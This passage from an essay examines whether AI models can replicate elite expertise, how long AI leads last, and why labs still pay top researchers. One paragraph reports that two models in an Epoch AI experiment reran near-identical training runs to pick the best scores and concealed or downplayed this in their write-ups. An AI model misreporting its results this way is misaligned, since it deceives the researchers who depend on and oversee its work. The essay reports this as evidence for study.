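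Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. A different constant fraction would make little difference, but if the fraction changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Anson Ho have since written, in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* series, that the whole debate relies on weaker data than most people realise. They want laboratories or researchers to run experiments, for instance by observing what happens when teams have less compute.

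The balance may be different outside AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American figures, in which labour is about 70 percent of research and development spending, to estimate that ten times as much thinking would produce about five times as much research effort. It also allows for a delay of a few years before the extra effort produces new technology. The calculation assumes that thinking can replace equipment without limit, which is optimistic for laboratory science. The United States has about 146,000 medical scientists, and Inference Magazine calculates that running ten times as many experiments of the same quality would take about 1.4 million people, plus buildings for them to work in.

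Sometimes a model can replace the experiment. Biologists used to find a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and firing x-rays at them. This was slow and hard to automate. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from decades of those results to predict the shape directly. This is the most encouraging precedent for running many copies, but many fields have no similarly large collection of past results to learn from.

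### From scarce people to scarce chips

AI companies' spending already shows that compute is the scarce input. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports, Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff. Stock market filings from MiniMax and Z.ai show the same pattern on a smaller scale. MiniMax, for example, spent $180 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025.

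Spending on compute has grown quickly since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's AI investment by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand.

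Chips are doing more work per dollar, but use is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The price of renting compute at short notice has risen at least 40 percent since its low in February 2026, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. An owner may therefore have a model whose copies could do the work of a million people, but lack the chips to run most of them.

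The copies also need electricity. The AI chips that companies had bought by the start of 2026 together needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Artificial Analysis uses agents per megawatt as its main measure of AI hardware for this reason. A company that cannot get a larger power connection can still run more copies if its next chips do more with the same power.

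Chips are easier to multiply than experts. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and no university can double its output of physicists that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu sketch an economy in which AI systems also make the chips, so that each doubling of the chip stock would multiply the growth rate by 2ᶜ, though they admit that many of the assumptions are unrealistic. A factory for the most advanced chips takes three to five years to build, and copying a model does not shorten that time, which is partly why governments now treat chips as a strategic resource.

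The same formula shows how much a stolen model is worth to a rival that is short of chips. Suppose c is 1 and the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute. If it trains its own model, both T and I are a tenth of the leader's, and its output is a hundredth of the leader's. If it steals the leader's weights, it gets the benefit of the leader's T, and its output rises to a tenth. The theft makes the rival ten times as productive, but the leader can still run ten copies for every one of the rival's.

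## Can copies of a model do the work of elite experts?

Running many copies of a model, or stealing one, provides expertise only if the model has some. The argument's fourth premise was that a trained model stores "some" expertise, but the amount varies greatly with the kind of work. The most impressive results so far are in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

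On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected pattern. It implies that a standard formula gives the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, to within about 1.1 million, and it gives similar guarantees for numbers too large to count up to. Mathematicians had expected the problem to remain beyond AI for longer. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

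Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge published a proof written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, and used two independent tools to compare the theorem it proves with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. People could therefore know that the result was right without trusting Claude or understanding its argument.

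It is harder to say whether Alpöge's or Claude's expertise produced the proof. Alpöge had found a simpler problem in which two very different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, by his account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof repeatedly applies an operation called a theta lift, and Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X, which means a thousand lifts for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the account and reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

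The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks many people have misread the achievement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's own account agrees with the first point, but the second is a guess, since Claude did not try the problem without him. Marcus also called the 250,000-page proof inelegant. Three days later someone posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed the checks.

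Only the model's contribution can be copied, which matters for technological advantage. A company that stole this version of Claude would have a collaborator able to outpace a leading mathematician once the approach was right. But it would not have Alpöge, so it would need someone else who could recognise a promising approach. Some people outside Anthropic can do this, but not many.

### Coding tasks and their length

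Proofs of famous conjectures are rare events, so they say little about how reliably a model does expert work. METR, the AI evaluation group, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

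p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the model can run.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

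That is a high standard, but employers expect experts to succeed more than half the time. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Low reliability matters less when a computer can check the work, because the owner can run several copies and keep an answer that passes. Otherwise, a person has to check the answers to find the failures.

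The exact length of a time horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

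Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises the more serious objection that METR favours tasks a computer can score, while most work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. One estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI found on real work and 177 times Google's, which would put the real figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

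Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam's comparison also derives the 26.7 hours from scores on another index, rather than from a METR measurement. And employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, which lowers a model's success rate on short and long tasks alike. Even so, a factor of 30 suggests that a model can match an expert on a well-defined problem and still fail at much of the expert's everyday work.

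When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting point.

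### Inventing something new

AI research is a good test of whether models can replace elite experts, because it combines engineering, which models do well, with choosing what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that covered the whole process. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a training method of their own. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, the equivalent of 125 chips running for a day.

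On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have achieved this improvement by reusing older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement too, but the researchers found that its method had not improved performance.

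Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. Training is partly random, so if scores vary by about one point from run to run (a standard deviation of one), the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The researchers had to check every result by hand, which took some of the expert time that the models were meant to save.

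Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also began rebuilding it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 failed to match the original even when the researchers gave it the paper. Access to the idea was evidently not enough to reproduce its results, just as the British laser builders had the journal articles but still could not get a laser to fire.

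Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. The work came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project that had earlier got an agent to build an app and publish it on Apple's App Store, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

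Two questions are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Test results can also depend heavily on the software around a model. MINT Research reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on a reasoning test called ARC when the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and 38.3 percent when the software kept that reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. An agent on a long research project could easily lose earlier reasoning in the same way.

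Other evidence is mixed but does not change the picture much. In experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, some models chose and carried out experiments far better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that an automated system called The AI Scientist wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review at a workshop. The workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions, so this result shows competence more than elite ability.

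These systems all worked alone. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the approach and a computer checked the result, but an agent inventing a training method has neither kind of help. That probably explains much of why one model can help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics while another cannot match a single recent paper on its own subject.

### What AI companies report about themselves

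Companies pair their best models with experienced researchers in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the increase is more informative than the 26 percent figure itself.

An earlier statement from Anthropic seems to go further. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. The two figures can both be right if they count different things. If Claude makes 95 of a project's 100 decisions and the researcher makes the other five, including which question to study, most people would still say that the researcher led the project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes the industry in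 roughly these terms, with AI systems running experiments and sometimes proposing ideas while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and better organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

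These statements are hard to reconcile. Much may have changed in seven weeks, during which the company released several models. Kavukcuoglu may also have been counting contributions, such as AI-written code, already included in the October report, which found no faster progress overall. An interview is weaker evidence than a report with figures, and a company's chief has reasons to sound impressive.

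Outsiders have examined only one of these companies closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version, saying it could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

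A doubling would be a large gain for the company, but it does not require models with elite research judgement. In Kwa's example, instant and free coding could be enough to double a team's output, even if people still came up with every idea. The doubling may also apply to only some abilities. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

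### Skill at the laboratory bench

There is less evidence on physical skill, and it is older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group, and the difference was not significant.

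Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, and tested whether a model can coach a beginner rather than whether it can do an expert's work.

Still, the result fits what Collins found about lasers. A model trained on every protocol can tell a novice to keep a sample sterile, but it may not notice the novice's sleeve brushing the dish, as an experienced colleague at the next bench would. Newer models can interpret photographs and video and might catch more of these mistakes, but testing that requires a new trial.

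### Learning what nobody wrote down

People acquire most of their tacit knowledge through practice rather than from text. A cyclist, for example, learns by wobbling and correcting. Models learn from text, but they can also acquire tacit knowledge in a similar way to the cyclist, through reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times, and a computer tests the eight programs. Two pass and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the developer then adjusts the weights to reduce

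L = −Σ (rᵢ − r̄) log q(yᵢ | x)

where x is the problem, yᵢ is the model's i-th attempt, rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward, and q is the probability that the model gave to that attempt. Without the term in brackets, this would be the loss for imitating a teacher's answers. Here the answers are the model's own. The two that passed each count for +0.75, so training makes them more likely, and the six that failed each count for −0.25, so training makes them less likely. Nobody has to know why the two programs worked.

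If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every term in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. Practice therefore requires a model that already succeeds occasionally and a dependable way to tell success from failure.

Practice can take a model beyond anything people could have taught it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) gave a program called AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go and had it play against itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

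AlphaGo Zero's skill is tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the program plays far better than anyone can explain, and nobody can read its strategy from the weights. Tacit knowledge is hard for people to acquire and to pass on. It can also be hard for a model to acquire, but the model's owner can then pass it on by copying the model exactly.

How much expertise models can acquire this way depends on the kind of tacit knowledge it involves. Collins later distinguished three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The first stays unwritten only because people keep it secret or never think to mention it, like the length of the wire in the laser. A model can often rediscover such things if it can experiment. The second depends on the body, like balance on a bicycle, and a machine needs sensors and some way to move before it can practise. The third comes from living among other people. Collins's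 example is cycling in traffic, where a rider has to know what local drivers expect, which varies by country.

A scientist's sense of which questions are worth asking is probably hard for a model to learn from feedback, because other scientists decide whether a result is interesting, and they often disagree and may take years to make up their minds. A program that tests code in a second can give one copy of a model 86,400 lessons a day. A research programme that takes two years to succeed or fail gives only one lesson in that time, and running more copies would not make it come sooner.

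Developers can speed this up by asking experts to rate a model's work, or by training a second model to predict the ratings. But then the model learns to earn high ratings, which is not quite the same as doing good work. Owen and Bye think something similar explains the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's experiment, where the models raised their scores without improving their methods. Better feedback may come from ordinary use. Whenever an engineer at Google DeepMind corrects an AI-written change, the correction records judgement that nobody had written down, and the company could train on it.

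### Which expertise can now be copied

How easily a model can copy a skill depends less on how hard the skill is for people than on how fast and easy it is to check the results. This is why models reached the frontier of mathematics, where very few people can work, before they could design an evaluation that METR's staff would use.

At the chipmaker with forty engineers described at the start of the argument, a model could probably already do much of the engineers' programming and much of the circuit design that a simulator can test. A rival that stole the model would get that expertise too. The model is less likely to have learned why one machine produces faulty chips on humid days, unless the factory recorded enough data for it to find the pattern. The chipmaker would still want its senior engineers to decide which manufacturing process to develop next, because it will not know for years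 whether they chose well.

So the people a company still needs are those who choose the problems, notice when a result is wrong and do the physical work. In AI research there may be only a few of them, but each can now direct many copies, which makes them more valuable to their employer and a greater loss if they leave for a competitor with a similar model. The range of work that models can do is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's researchers think that a model from a year earlier would have scored far worse on their test, and the models in the biology trial are older still.

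## How long does a lead in AI last before others match it?

Measuring a lead in AI requires deciding when two models are equally capable. Developers test their models on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), but not all use the same ones, and a benchmark is little help in comparing the best models once they get nearly everything right.

### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

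score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If k is 0.2, a model 5 points more capable should score 73 percent, and one 5 points less capable should score 27 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once, so nobody has to judge which benchmarks are hard. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

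SCSP puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 on this index and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap in time is

5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 4.3 months

This assumes that the best models improved steadily and that both scores are accurate. Release dates offer a check on the first assumption. The first model to reach K3's score of 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 133 days before K3. That gap is 4.4 months, close to the estimate of about four. The second assumption is weaker because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the other models' scores are right, K3 was 217 days behind at the bottom of that range and 84 days behind at the top, so the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

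The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast scores are rising. Before reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so a 5-point gain took ten months. Progress may now be faster than 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), more than 11 points above Fable 5, which came out five months earlier. At that speed, a 5-point gain would take about two months, though two releases are too few to establish a new trend.

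### The estimates

In the same data, Chinese developers took 18 months to match the score of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The first Chinese model to do so was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Chinese developers then matched OpenAI's o1-mini in four months, o3 in nine, GPT-5 in eight and GPT-5.3 Codex in five. SCSP's series of American and Chinese scores, which it estimated from a chart, follows a similar pattern. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025.

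Most other estimates measure how much earlier the leader reached the follower's level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finds the first day that a publicly available closed model (one whose weights are private) scored as high. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and averaged the results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

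The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models to find the earlier American model whose results each one matches. It has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and a Z.ai model, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity: the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

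| Source | What it compares with earlier closed models | Date (2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | January–May | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | July | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | July | 4–7 months |
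| Mozilla | Open-weight models, task length | September | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | December | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | December | 6 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Its estimate was only four months because it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the estimate rose to six months.

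The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. When Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro to customers in October, the model scored above every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 on another Artificial Analysis index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than three weeks later.

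The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, and the Epoch Capabilities Index gives about the same figure. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts it only 2.2 months behind. R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's count and 34 days behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI scores R1 above the two reasoning models that OpenAI released in September 2024, so its count starts with the full version of o1 in December. A small difference in scores can add or remove three months.

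A model can also match its rivals at one kind of work and be far behind at another. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

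### Why the real gap is probably longer

Nearly all these estimates cover only public models, and companies may have had better ones for months. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Moonshot matched its score in January 2026, nine months after the release but 13 months after the announcement, though OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Followers can also hold models back, and if both sides waited equally long, the gap between public models would match the actual lead. But the leaders probably have more reason to wait. Epoch AI notes that they sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

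Followers may also look closer to the leader than they are because they train for the benchmarks. If a developer trains its model on thousands of problems that resemble a public test, the model's score may rise more than its general ability. CAISI's results suggest that something like this happened with GLM-5.2. It scored 75 percent to GPT-5.5's 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, but only 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

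PortBench may be harder, and a hard test separates good models better than an easy one. But *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, many of the lags in the table are too short.

### Why rivals catch up

A follower could close the gap by copying the leader's model through distillation, but also by using published methods, doing good engineering of its own or getting more chips. Most followers probably do several of these at once, though these explanations for a closing gap lead to somewhat different predictions.

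If a follower gains its abilities mainly through distillation, its model should be strong where the leader's model answers freely and weak where it refuses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this reasoning to explain the results of Moonshot's K3. K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored only 32 percent on a test of writing attacks on the Chrome browser, against 76 percent for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could have collected few such answers from Claude.

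Other results don't fit this explanation well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but only one from December 2025 in general ability. American agencies accuse Z.ai, GLM's developer, of distillation too, so its models should have the same weakness. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Moonshot's October model had caught up with Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. The filters may have let some useful answers through, but Z.ai and Moonshot probably had other ways to teach their models hacking.

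If the second explanation, published methods, is right, a gap should close soon after a leader reveals how it did something and widen when leaders reveal less. R1's release four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models fits this explanation, as does the wider gap later in 2025. But the gap could also have widened because American companies were adding chips faster.

Access to chips does not seem to decide how long a lead lasts. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot must have made up for the missing compute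 some other way. Amazon faces no American export controls at home, yet its Ergo is three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. More chips may have helped with later Chinese models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips.

Good independent engineering should sometimes put a follower ahead, as K3 was in front-end coding, and should also produce gains without a bigger model. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every improvement came from later stages of training. This could reflect skilled engineering or distillation, since distilled answers are most useful in those stages.

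Benchmark scores cannot show whether Moonshot's K3 owes its performance to distillation, which means training on the answers of another model, the "teacher". The scores measure whether a model solved a problem, not how it learned to. Even SCSP, whose report warns about distillation, accepts that "convergence does not establish causation". The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into smaller models, but only Moonshot could run that test on K3.

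Anthropic's new defences may provide a rougher test of how much distillation matters. If they really cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 percent or more, and Chinese models then fall further behind, distillation was probably important. If the lag stays about the same, the other explanations become more likely, though companies that lost access to Claude could instead be distilling another American model. Distillation has probably shortened some of the lags, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the catching up.

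### What a few months are worth

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Even GPT-4's lead over Chinese models on Epoch AI's index lasted less than half as long.

But a month's lead is worth more when capabilities change quickly. METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, so a developer four months ahead has a model that can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as its rival's model can. With a six-month lead, the tasks are 3.2 times as long, and with a four-year lead they would be about 10,000 times as long, if the trend somehow lasted that long. A lead of a few months also gives a developer time to finish projects before a rival has an equally good model. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a four-month lead is enough time for nearly three projects of that length.

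A leader can also stay ahead by releasing a better model before others match its last one. Chinese developers have matched one American model after another, but in Epoch AI's data an American model has held the highest score at every point from March 2023 to August 2026. Interconnects similarly argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open-weight models in "perpetual catch-up".

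For some purposes, however, a follower doesn't need the best model. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was a copy of a 1945 design, but it could destroy a city even though American designs had since improved. The same is partly true of hacking. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A better American model does not make those attacks fail. But if open-weight models are six months behind, defenders with access to the best closed models have about six months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model equally good at exploiting them.

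## What happens to a company's advantage when expertise can be copied?

A company that could copy its best engineers would have little reason to outbid anyone for another one. AI developers are closer than any other companies to being able to do this, yet since 2025 they have paid some of the highest prices ever for technical staff.

### The hiring contest

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to help lead a new "superintelligence" laboratory. According to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), the laboratory hired eight researchers from OpenAI within two weeks, and OpenAI's chief research officer compared this to a burglary.

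The best-known figure from that summer is a $100 million signing bonus, and the people involved disagree about it. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive confirmed Meta was making offers, and that an Anthropic co-founder said they were real. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered even more, $250 million over four years, to one researcher who had co-founded a start-up.

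Pay also appears to be high for employees well below star level. Anthropic's staff now cost it more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). In China, pay for elite specialists has reached 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves*).

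Paying this much has not made people stay. 宁明亮Seerning cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), the start-up Thinking Machines Lab lost four of its co-founders within a year, and one reportedly joined OpenAI two days after announcing that she was leaving for health reasons. Anthropic has done better at attracting researchers, but its chief executive has warned staff that more and more recruits are coming for the money.

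### Why companies still pay

Much of what a developer learns while building a model stays with its staff rather than in the weights. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that Chinese researchers call this knowledge the "recipe", which covers how large to make the model, how to mix the data, what order to train in, and which tricks matter. A recruiter quoted in the article guesses that only about 200 people in China could lead a large first-stage training run.

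The cost of compute makes such people valuable. Anthropic has recently been spending almost $10 billion a quarter on it, so a researcher whose decisions saved 1 percent would save about $400 million a year. That is more than Meta reportedly offered its most expensive recruit for four years' work. Nobody has published evidence that one person saves that much, and a company could easily credit a star with what a team achieved. Still, given these figures, a very large offer is not obviously irrational.

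Copying also makes these people more valuable. When a researcher improves a model, every instance of the new version has the improvement, whereas an engineer's improvement to one disk drive factory doesn't help the others until someone improves them too. So although AI models lower the market price of an ordinary programmer's skills, they can raise the pay of someone who knows how to train the next model.

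宁明亮Seerning argues that the extra pay is tied to the bottleneck rather than the person, and will disappear if the bottleneck moves. That seems right, because if models learn to choose experiments as well as the best researchers do, a company will no longer need to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for someone who can.

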